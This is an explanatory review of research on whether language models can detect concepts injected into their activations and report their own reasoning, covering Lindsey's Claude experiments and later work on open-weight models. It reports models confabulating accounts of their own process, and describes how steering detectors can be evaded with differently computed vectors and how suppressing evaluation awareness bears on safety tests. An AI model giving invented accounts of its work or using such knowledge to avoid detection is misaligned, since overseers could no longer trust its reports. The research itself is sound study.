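# Whether language models can detect anomalies in their own processing, and whether they can report their ordinary reasoning

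## What does it mean for a language model to notice or report its own processing?

When a user asks a large language model such as Claude or Gemini how it works, the model usually gives a fluent answer. Over the past few years, researchers have tried to find out whether such answers depend on what happens inside the model or only repeat what people tend to write on the subject. They mostly call this topic introspection, the term in psychology and philosophy for a person's ability to observe their own mental states.

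Noticing and reporting its own processing can be very different tasks for a language model. A user might ask, "Do you notice anything unusual in your processing?" A correct reply can simply be "yes" if the model's internal state departs from what the context would normally produce, and "no" otherwise. The model doesn't need to say what the departure is or where it came from. A user might also ask, after the model has solved a problem, "How did you get that answer?" A correct reply has to name the steps that actually produced the answer and leave out steps that never happened. Describing a textbook method is incorrect if the model used another, even when both give the same result.

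People's ability to detect anomalies also differs from their ability to explain ordinary processing. A driver can hear that an engine sounds wrong without being able to explain how it works. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens with the example of a reader whose brain turns lines and curves into words and adjusts their posture. The reader has no access to these processes but can describe an image that pops into their head. So a system that can report on one part of its processing and not another would not be odd in principle.

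Here, "notice" and "detect" refer to a model's behaviour. A model detects an alteration to its processing if it reports one when someone has made one and reports none otherwise.

### Activations, concept vectors and injection

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does further calculations. After the last layer, it gives a score to every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. Someone who reads only the conversation never sees them, but researchers who have the model on their own machines can record and change them.

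Each token position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Anything added to the stream at layer 20 remains there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A list of numbers can also serve as a direction in space, and this makes it possible to isolate something like a concept. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, did so in the work that most later experiments follow. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave a model the prompt "Tell me about", followed by a word, and recorded its activations just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. What remains is a concept vector. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write the recipe, and the step of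 adding the vector to a model that is busy with something else, as two formulas:

v = a_concept − a_baseline

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, α is the strength of the injection, and h′ is the altered stream that the remaining layers receive. Suppose a toy model has three numbers per position, and its activations are (3, 1, 0) on text about bread and (1, 1, 1) at baseline. The concept vector for bread is the difference, (2, 0, −1). If the residual stream is (0.5, 2, 1) while the model reads a sentence about tax law, an injection of strength 2 changes it to (4.5, 2, −1) without changing the sentence itself. The middle number stays the same because the bread and baseline activations do not differ there. Real models have thousands of numbers per position, and experimenters often add the vector at many positions at once, but the arithmetic is the same.

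The strengths reported for these vectors are not comparable across studies. Lederman and Mahowald multiply the raw difference between concept and baseline by α, so a strength of 2 means twice that difference. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, normalize the vector to length one and then scale it to the size of the activation it will be added to, so a strength of 2 means twice the size of that activation. A concept vector may also represent more than the concept it is named for, as Lindsey acknowledges. He records activations when the model is about to talk about the word, so the "bread" vector may include a push towards mentioning bread as well as the idea of it.

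The logit lens takes the calculation that normally turns the last layer's numbers into next-token scores (logits) and applies it to an earlier layer, which gives a rough reading of which words the model favors at that layer. Lederman and Mahowald use it to compare "yes" with "no" layer by layer. A prefill is text that someone else writes into the model's side of the conversation, so that the model appears to have given an answer it never generated. Post-training turns a raw text predictor, the base model, into an assistant with a consistent manner, including in how it talks about itself. Two assistants with the same base model can therefore answer a question about their inner states differently. For that reason, Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that had the same base model as the public ones but different post-training, which made them less inclined to refuse.

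### Why conversation cannot settle the matter

Asking a model whether it can observe its own processing is an unreliable test, because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often describe their inner lives. This gives models what Lindsey calls "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six lines and then listed six stages of work, including jotting down words and phrases, picturing the animals on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm. It had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan accept that "I chose a simple rhyme scheme" might correspond to something,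 since the rhyme in the opening couplet did influence the rhymes that followed. But they think by far the most likely explanation for the account is that the model was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

A model's denials about itself are no more reliable than its claims. Comșa and Shanahan also asked an older Gemini model to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In most cases it falsely replied that it had no such setting. Models can also draw on more than human autobiography when they describe themselves. Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that Claude's representation of itself draws on science-fiction archetypes, and that the model associates its assistant character with robots, films and news articles about ChatGPT.

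A model can produce the same words whether its report depends on its internal state or only imitates a report that does. Further questions don't settle which it is, because the answers are open to the same doubt. Concept injection helps because the experimenter adds a concept to the model's internal state and so knows part of the truth in advance. If the model's answers differ between injection trials and control trials, which use the same prompt without an injection, the injection caused the difference. Models sometimes pass this test, but far from always.

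A model's explanation of how it got an answer is harder to check than its report of an anomaly that researchers planted. Researchers don't know the steps of an ordinary calculation in advance, so they must work out by other means what the model did before they can mark its explanation right or wrong.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as a demonstration of "introspective awareness" only if it meets four conditions: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

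The simplest requirement is accuracy: the description has to be true. A model that claims to know a fact it doesn't know fails this requirement, as does Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud.

To be grounded, a model's description of its own state must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A description can be true without meeting this requirement. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such systems). The statement is correct, but the model produces it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

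Internality requires the path from a model's state to its description of that state to run inside the model, not through text it has already written. Comșa and Shanahan found that Gemini could sometimes infer its sampling temperature from sentences it had written, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection because a causal chain links the setting to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reject it. They compare it to a person who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that somebody used on them in their sleep. They also reran the experiment on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, asking each to write either a factual or a crazy sentence before judging its temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence,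 almost regardless of the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

Lindsey agrees with Song and colleagues, and he counts a detection only if the model reports it before mentioning the injected word. Zou and colleagues use a stricter test, scoring only the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything that could reveal the injection.

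Metacognitive representation is the hardest condition to establish. Lindsey requires that, before or during the report, the model contain the information that it is having the thought it reports. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual words, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last one. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but before that last word the model contained nothing like the information that it was having a thought about love. Lindsey tests for such information indirectly, by asking whether the model detects an injected thought at all, since a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". He concedes that this does not show the representation itself, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt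 that a "yes" requires such a representation.

A model's reports could in principle meet these conditions for some of its states and not for others. The conditions also apply to explanations of ordinary reasoning, but they require much more there. "Yes, something is unusual" contains one claim, while an account of how a model reached an answer may contain six, and each must be true and must depend on the step it describes.

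### Privileged access and confabulation

Internality is close to the older philosophical idea of privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people do not have. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hungry person, who knows directly that they are hungry, while everyone else has to infer it from their face, behaviour or words. For language models, they propose a strict definition that requires both that an outside observer with only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover a quantity, and that the model can access that quantity because its internal states encode it.

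Song and colleagues use a different definition, under which a model introspects when its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model can meet this definition even if an outsider could learn about the same states by measuring its activations, provided that takes more computation. The model can also be wrong some of the time.

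Concept injection meets the privileged access requirement by design, because the prompt is the same whether or not researchers inject a concept. The evidence is less settled for other kinds of self-report, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. Privileged access may also be less impressive than it sounds. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that labels a film review as positive is reading the label off its own hidden states, which no one calls introspection.

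A language model confabulates when it lacks access to a state or process but still gives a plausible report of it, so the report has no basis in what it describes. The term comes from the study of people, who often confabulate too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people regularly explain their own behaviour by causes that had little to do with it. Confabulation differs from lying because it involves no intent to deceive, and a confabulated report may still be true by luck.

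A single report can include both claims that an experiment can confirm and claims that it can't. In one example, Lindsey injected Claude Opus 4.1 with a vector he had derived from text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, and the experiment can confirm both claims. The model also said that the thought seemed "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. The experiment can't confirm that description, and Lindsey suspects that the prompt's wording may have suggested it.

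Metacognitive sensitivity, in the strict sense, is how well a person's or a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Psychologists developed this measure within signal-detection theory. Researchers also use the term more loosely to mean how well self-reports track internal states of any kind.

None of these definitions requires consciousness, which is why Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" rather than "mental states". Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of Lindsey's experiments, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (raw subjective experience) from access consciousness (the information a system can use in reasoning and put into words). The experiments do not address subjective experience. According to Anthropic, one could at most read them as hinting at a rudimentary form of access consciousness,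 and even that depends on mechanisms that nobody understood when the results came out.

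## Can models tell when their activations have been altered?

Some models can sometimes tell when their activations have been altered. In 2025 Lindsey tested nine public versions of Claude. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, reported and correctly named a concept injected into their activations in about one in five trials. Smaller models from other developers have since reached much higher rates, but only after training on the task.

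### How the injected-thoughts experiment works

Lindsey chose 50 random words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy, poetry and amphitheaters. He made a concept vector for each one by the subtraction described earlier, with 100 other words as the baseline, and injected it at the layer he had taken it from. Poor results at a layer may therefore occur because the concept is weakly represented there or because later layers make little use of it.

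In the prompt, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the inner workings of models, and says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. They say they will do this on 50% of trials and that the rest are controls. After a prewritten "Ok." in the model's turn, the user announces trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

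Injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues to the end of the model's reply. The model processes the explanation with its activations intact and the question with the vector added. The vector is also added while the model writes its answer, which makes the model more likely to mention the concept whether or not it has detected anything.

For every model, Lindsey tried layers from the beginning to the end of the stack and injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to meet four conditions:

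- It answers yes, the model detects an injected thought.
- It names the injected concept or something closely related.
- It claims the detection before it mentions the concept.
- It is coherent, with no garbled text or hallucinations.

It matters whether a model claims to detect an injection before or after it writes the injected word, because it can read what it has already written. In one trial with a late-layer injection, the model first denied detecting anything and then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters". It broke off, remarked that this was odd, and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. A reader of the transcript could have worked that out from the out-of-place word. When the claim comes first, the preceding text could equally have come from a control trial, so the model can't infer an injection from it.

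The grading instructions are a little looser than this reasoning requires. They allow the model to claim detection at the same time as it names the concept. One of their sample successes is "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept, which is close to the "I am thinking about love" case that Lindsey excludes. If many of the successes took this form, the success rate would overstate how often the models detected anything before naming it.

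### What Lindsey found

Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, it succeeded on about 20% of trials with a strength of 2 and did about as well with a strength of 4. It did much worse at other layers. Opus 4 reached a similar rate. The other Claude models scored lower, and the more capable of them were not reliably better.

A rate of 20% in 50 trials is about 10 successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The 20% is also the highest score from many combinations of layer and strength, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually somewhat inflated by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain much of it, though, since a second run with a slightly different prompt gave 18%.

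Lindsey designed that second prompt to test a less interesting explanation. A concept vector pushes a model to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect an injected thought may be the easiest way to bring it up. He changed the last line to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention amphitheaters without claiming anything about its own state, yet it claimed to detect injected thoughts about as often as before. A general bias towards answering "yes" needs separate tests.

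The production models, which Anthropic released publicly, never falsely claimed an injection in 100 control trials. This matters as much as the 20% detection rate, because a model that always answered "yes" would never miss an injection. Some unreleased variants that were less prone to refusing did often claim injections on control trials. One, a variant of Opus 4, most often named "apple" and "elephant". Base models also had fairly high false-positive rates, and none named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to drawing out the ability.

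The kind of vector also mattered. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success with famous people, countries, objects and verbs. Lindsey also tried random vectors, which stand for no particular concept. Opus 4.1 reported none of them until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it claimed an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. A concept vector a quarter as large produced more claims, so the size of a disturbance does not by itself determine whether the model reports it.

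All these results come from a prompt that tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time with a concept injected. The injection evidently affected the answers, but only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. In one of those, the model described amphitheaters "made of pure cognitive structure". The 20% rate of false claims also shows that the model's perfect record on control trials depended on the original prompt.

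### How detection fails

Even at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 failed on about four in five trials. At low strengths, it usually reported detecting nothing. The vector may have been too weak to notice, but the model failed to report some concepts even at strengths where it reported others.

Sometimes the model denies an injection in words that the injection has plainly influenced. When the vector for "ocean" was added, the model once replied that there was no injected thought and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey counts this as a failure, although he allows that the model may have registered the injection internally while some other tendency, such as a trained habit of refusing, shaped the answer. Older production models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and their variants that refused less often did better.

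Injecting a concept at high strength causes what Lindsey calls "brain damage". The concept takes over the reply, and the model stops answering the question. With "dust" injected, it described a faint speck of dust as though one were in front of it. With "vegetables" injected, it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Detection therefore works only in a narrow range, where the vector is strong enough to affect the answer but too weak to replace it.

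Late recognition, as in the amphitheaters reply, was more common with injections in later layers. Less processing then remains before the model picks a word, which may be why it mentions the concept before reporting the injection.

Lindsey counts an incoherent reply as a failed trial, but Lederman and Mahowald, who repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, exclude incoherent replies from their detection rates, so their percentages are not directly comparable with his.

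### How much a claim of detection would be worth

If a model's reports were used as an alarm for changes to its activations, the alarm's usefulness would depend on how often alterations happen, as well as on the model's hit rate and false-positive rate. The calculation below is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often alterations happen in ordinary use. Lindsey did not propose such an alarm.

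By the usual standard, an experiment with no false claims in 100 control trials cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false claims in 100 trials is (1 − f)^100, which is still about 5% when f is 3%.

Take that 3% as the pessimistic case, along with a hit rate of 20%, and suppose that someone has altered 1 conversation in 100. In 10,000 conversations, the results would look like this:

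| | Model claims an injection | Model claims none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Unaltered | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 317 | 9,683 | 10,000 |

Only 20 of the 317 claims would be correct, or about 6%. The same calculation as a formula, with h for the hit rate and b for the share of altered conversations, is

P(altered | claim) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The user would learn even less if the model said that it detected nothing. The chance of an alteration would fall only from 1% to about 0.8% (80 in 9,683).

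The experiment altered activations in half of the trials, so at the same two rates, about 87% of the model's claims would be correct. The figure drops to 6% in the other case entirely because alterations are much rarer there.

Lindsey's scoring also required the model to name the concept, so the 20% hit rate measures detection and identification together. An alarm needs only detection, but even if the hit rate for detection alone were 40%, about 12% of claims would be correct, which is still poor. A lower false-positive rate would help far more. If 3,000 control trials produced no false claims, the upper limit on that rate would fall to about 0.1%, and two-thirds of claims would be correct even with the original 20% hit rate. A user would therefore learn more about the alarm's value from additional control trials than from a modest rise in the hit rate.

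Without the explanation in the prompt, a "yes" from the model would be nearly useless as a warning. If the model says "yes" in 42% of altered conversations and 20% of unaltered ones, only about 2% of its "yes" answers would come from altered conversations, barely above the 1% base rate.

### Can training make detection reliable?

Researchers often steer a model by injecting vectors into it to change its behavior. Some safety tests rely on steering and assume that the model cannot detect it. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) tests this assumption by training models to detect steering.

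They fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training examples used 500 concepts at six strengths, with a vector injected about two-thirds of the way through the model at the last token of the prompt. The models learned to answer with sentences such as "I detect an injected thought about" the concept, and to say no when nothing had been injected. Half of the full training set consisted of ordinary instructions, to limit the damage to the models' other abilities.

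Rivera and Africa then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training, including words in 13 languages and topics such as chess notation and legal language.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Identification after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
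| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models claimed an injection on the 125 clean trials, but with that few trials, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.4%. In the illustration above, with that rate and 95.5% detection, about 29% of claims would be correct. Other results also give some reason to doubt that the rate is zero. When Rivera and Africa varied the token at which they injected the vector, Gemma 2 9B had false-positive rates of 4% to 6%. When they trained and tested the same model with injections only a quarter of the way through its layers, it claimed an injection on every clean trial.

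#### Why the trained models miss some vectors

Rivera and Africa expected detection to be learnable because of a standard result in signal detection. If a model's activations vary from prompt to prompt in a roughly bell-shaped way, the ease of detecting an injection depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the injected vector, α is its strength, and Σ describes how much the activations ordinarily vary in each direction. In one dimension, the formula is the size of the injected change divided by the usual spread. A change of 4 units stands out if the activations normally vary by 1 unit, but is much harder to distinguish if they normally vary by 4.

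The formula predicts that detection will rise steeply once the injection is strong enough. Gemma 2 9B behaved this way, detecting none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at a strength of 1, and 94% at a strength of 2.

Detection also depends on the direction of the injected vector, so a model trained to detect injections in some directions can miss equally large ones in others. Rivera and Africa tested this by computing vectors for the same concepts with other methods and scaling them all to the same size. They compared each with the training vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the similarity was about 0.7 or more, the model detected 64% to 96% of the injections. When it was below 0.3, the model detected 1% to 9%, and it detected no injections in random directions.

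Part of this narrowness probably comes from the training. One in eight examples in the detection data contained a random vector, with "no injection" as the correct answer. Rivera and Africa therefore count it as a success when Gemma 2 9B denies an injection on 94% of trials with random vectors. But each denial is a miss if the test is whether a model can tell that its activations have been altered, since random vectors alter them too. The trained models have learned to recognize a certain kind of concept vector. Rivera and Africa point out that someone could steer such a model unnoticed by computing the vector with a different method.

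Text can mislead the models too. Gemma 2 9B named the injected concept 89% of the time when the prompt labeled the injected thought with a different concept, and 70% of the time when the surrounding text described the model as discussing a different topic.

#### Detection without resistance

Training models to detect injected vectors did not protect them from being steered. Rivera and Africa gave five of the models 150 factual questions, before and after the training, while injecting vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave that wrong answer 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% of the time afterwards. The other four models also became easier to steer, by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

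Some of this increase occurs because the trained models write more coherently. Under strong injections, the untrained models often produced nonsense, which does not count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the replies from the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models kept writing fluently and disproportionately gave the targeted wrong answer.

The training itself also did damage. With no vector injected, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before training and 23% afterwards. Under the strongest push towards compliance, the rate rose from 19% before training to 55% afterwards. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of grade-school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the added weights down to 90% of full size raised the score to 33.2% with no loss of detection.

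Rivera and Africa trace the lack of resistance to how detection works in Gemma 2 9B. Over the layers after the injection, the model gradually turns the effects of different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which favors a "yes" answer to the detection question. This process doesn't remove the vector's effect on the model's other answers, so the model can correctly report that something has changed and still get an ordinary calculation wrong because of the change. Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would need separate training, in which the model has to answer correctly despite the injection.

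#### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how models detect injections, cites the high detection rates after fine-tuning as support for its finding that models have more introspective ability than they show by default. That may be right, but fine-tuning could instead have taught the models a new ability. They detected at most 8.1% of injections before they were trained on thousands of examples with the correct answers, and training on that scale can teach a model to do something new.

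Rivera and Africa's evidence falls somewhere in between. Gemma 2 9B already transformed injected vectors in a similar way before training, but the resulting direction did not lead the trained model to report anything. This suggests that later layers already contained information about the injection and that training connected it to the words "I detect". If so, the untrained model carried information about the alteration that it could not report, much as Lindsey's model carried the concept of the ocean while its output denied that anything was there.

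### What about models released in 2026?

A limited search in October 2026 found no injected-thoughts results for a model released that year. Lindsey ran his tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later papers have often used older open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, mainly studies Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model. It is therefore unknown whether detection has improved along with models' other abilities. The most capable models Lindsey tested gave his best results, but the others showed no clear trend.

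System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place for such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists none in its table of contents. It describes Mythos 5 as unusually skeptical of its self-reports and says that the model repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against evidence of its internal states. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic found that the later Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, saying that it could not introspect.

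Such statements are not a substitute for an injection test, which could show whether Opus 5's modesty is justified.

The answer would also affect how to interpret some of the experiments in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5. Some suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated, and others steer it away from thinking about how its work will be graded. If the model could detect these changes, it might behave differently because it noticed them, and not only because it was thinking less about evaluation or grading.

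## When a model notices an alteration, does it know what was altered?

A model can report that something is unusual without identifying it, and it can name a concept correctly without detecting anything unusual. Lindsey's success rate for Claude combines detection and naming, and he takes no position on whether the same process produces both. Later experiments on open-weight models scored the two separately, and several of the models detected injections far more often than they named the injected concept.

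### Why a correct name proves little

Adding the vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread", whether or not the question is about injected thoughts. Suppose the model has already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought about" and the experimenter is still adding the vector. This raises the score of "bread" as the next word, so the model will probably name the right concept even if its "yes" was a guess.

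Uzay Macar and colleagues make this point in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, so they concentrate on detection. Pushing a model towards "bread" does not by itself make it answer "yes".

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention makes a model describe its altered state accurately by a route that does not depend on that state. The injected-thoughts experiment is the only one they know of that they think rules this out, but their reason applies only to detecting an injection, not to naming what was injected. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, left naming out of their tests because of causal bypassing. They also found that in Llama 3.1 8B, injections raised the score of "yes" as much for unrelated factual questions as for questions about the injection,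 so that model showed no detection to compare with naming.

Counting how often a model correctly names what was injected cannot show that the model knows what it was. A more useful test is to vary the experimental conditions and see whether detection and naming change together.

### Detection without the right name

Lederman and Mahowald tested this on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open models in their families. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words and injected all 821 concepts at a range of layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. Claude 3 Haiku graded each reply, scoring whether the model claimed to detect an injection separately from whether it named the concept.

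| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of correct naming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

In Qwen, the rates of detecting an injection and naming it correctly peak 40 layers apart. In Llama, both rates peak at layer 30, where the model correctly named about two in five of the injections it detected.

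These percentages cover only coherent replies, and Lederman and Mahowald included an injection strength if at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer. If half the replies at some setting were coherent, a detection rate of 53.9% would mean the model detected about 27% of all injections at that setting.

There were also few control trials, only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model claimed an injection when there was none, but the actual false-positive rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The peak detection rates are well above these limits, but the lowest ones, 3.6% for Qwen and 4.3% for Llama, are below them.

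#### The "apple" answers

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, the wrong concept was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Dog" came next at 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, and one of Lindsey's Claude variants often named it in false alarms. Yet "apple" makes up only about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of subtitles.

A model that detects an anomaly but has no information about its content would likely fall back on a default like this. If it had partial information, injecting "trumpets" should sometimes lead it to guess another instrument. Even excluding the "apple" answers, Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

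It is unclear why the default is "apple". Qwen's ordinary preference for the word may not explain it, because that preference varies with the prompt. With nothing injected, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only about 2% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. With the injection prompt and no injection, the logit lens shows "apple" at no more than 0.014% at any layer. Llama's preference is even harder to explain, because it gives "apple" only 0.01% when asked to name a word.

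The grading exaggerates how unrelated the wrong answers are. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader to be very lenient and accept any word with a related meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning", so near misses are not counted among the wrong answers. The rate of correct answers was still low, even though this leniency can only have raised it.

#### Putting the word in the transcript

The low naming rate could mean that naming is the harder part of a single process. To test whether noticing and naming can change independently, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the prewritten "Ok." in the model's first turn with the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. They compared the results with those from the original prompt.

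The extra word improved correct naming more than detection at every layer in both models. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8%, at layer 35), and its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1%, at layer 75). Llama's largest gains, both at layer 40, were 9.3 points for naming and 7.8 for detection.

Even a model with no access to the injected content could improve its guesses by naming the one word in the conversation that seems out of place. The same word did not lead either model to claim an injection in control trials, which suggests that the models were not detecting injections by noticing odd text.

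The separation is only partial, because detection also improved and Llama's two gains are similar in size. Qwen's unprimed detection rates in this comparison also stay below 37%, well short of the earlier peak of 53.9%, so the changes are more informative than the rates themselves.

#### Stopping the injection before the reply

In the experiments so far, the injection continued while the model wrote its answer. If the vector leads the model to the correct name by biasing its word choice, removing the vector before the reply should reduce correct naming without affecting detection. Lederman and Mahowald tested this on Qwen by stopping the injection at the last token of the user's question. They counted mentions of the exact concept word instead of relying on the grader, which they found too permissive.

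Detection hardly changed. The differences were not significant at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75, and were small at the others. Mentions of the concept fell sharply when the injection was at layer 50 or later. For these layers, the results link naming the concept to the vector's continuing push, and show that the model can claim an injection without it.

For injections at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Its detection claims are also most credible at those layers, because at many later layers it said "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had been injected. The clearest evidence that continued steering supplies the name therefore comes from layers where it is less clear that Qwen is detecting anything about itself. At layers 20 to 40, whatever produces the occasional correct name is already in place when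 the reply begins. It could be a lingering effect of steering on the prompt, or some access to the injected content.

#### When the name appears

Lederman and Mahowald also measured how many words into its reply Qwen named a concept, using injections at layers 20 to 35. "Apple" and other wrong answers came after about 12 words. Correct answers came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and about 43 when it was at layer 35. The grader also judged 2,915 coherent replies word by word. The first token was often enough to identify whether the model would claim an injection. Wrong names became identifiable next, and correct names last.

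This order makes it unlikely that the model retrieves the concept at the moment it detects the injection. Lederman and Mahowald think the model gives its default answer quickly unless the steering has had time to overcome it. By the fortieth word, a steered model may also have written something related to the concept and could instead work out the name from its own text. The difference at layer 20 is only about three words, so the timing is much weaker evidence there.

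Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection in these models is content-agnostic. They argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that when the models name it correctly, they do so because the vector steers their words. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent explanations after the fact. An earlier version of their paper also claimed that the models had direct access to the injection, based on a contrast between questions about the model itself and questions about another model. They withdrew that claim after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered detection. The four experiments do not depend on the withdrawn claim.

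### Can a model carry the concept without reporting it?

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has some information about which concept was injected when it later has to pick that concept from a list. This suggests that detection carries some information about content.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a model's 64 layers while it processed an opening message and a prewritten reply. They then removed the vector but kept the intermediate results the model had stored for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. In a second message, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The reply began with "The answer is", and they measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

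The model writes nothing of its own before that point, so the text is identical with and without an injection. It also processes the question with no vector present. Any difference in its answer has to come from the stored results of the first turn.

At first, the probability of "yes" was almost the same without an injection (0.2%) as with one (0.3%). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length and a cheerful text about gardening helped much less with this version of the question.

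The logit lens shows that the model's layers contain more evidence of the injection than its final answer reveals. This evidence appears around layer 48, is strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100% in injection trials, and drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in their two larger models, on trials where the models denied any injection.

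#### How much the model knew about the content

To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and gave the model a numbered list of all nine, with "no injection" as a tenth option. They shuffled the list between trials and required the model to answer with a number. This rules out the simplest form of the "bread" problem, because a push towards the word "bread" does not favor any particular digit.

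They measured the results in mutual information, which is the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I = H(guess) − H(guess | injected concept)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a model always guesses "truth", its guesses have no uncertainty, so I is 0. If it always guesses correctly, the first term is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and the second is 0.

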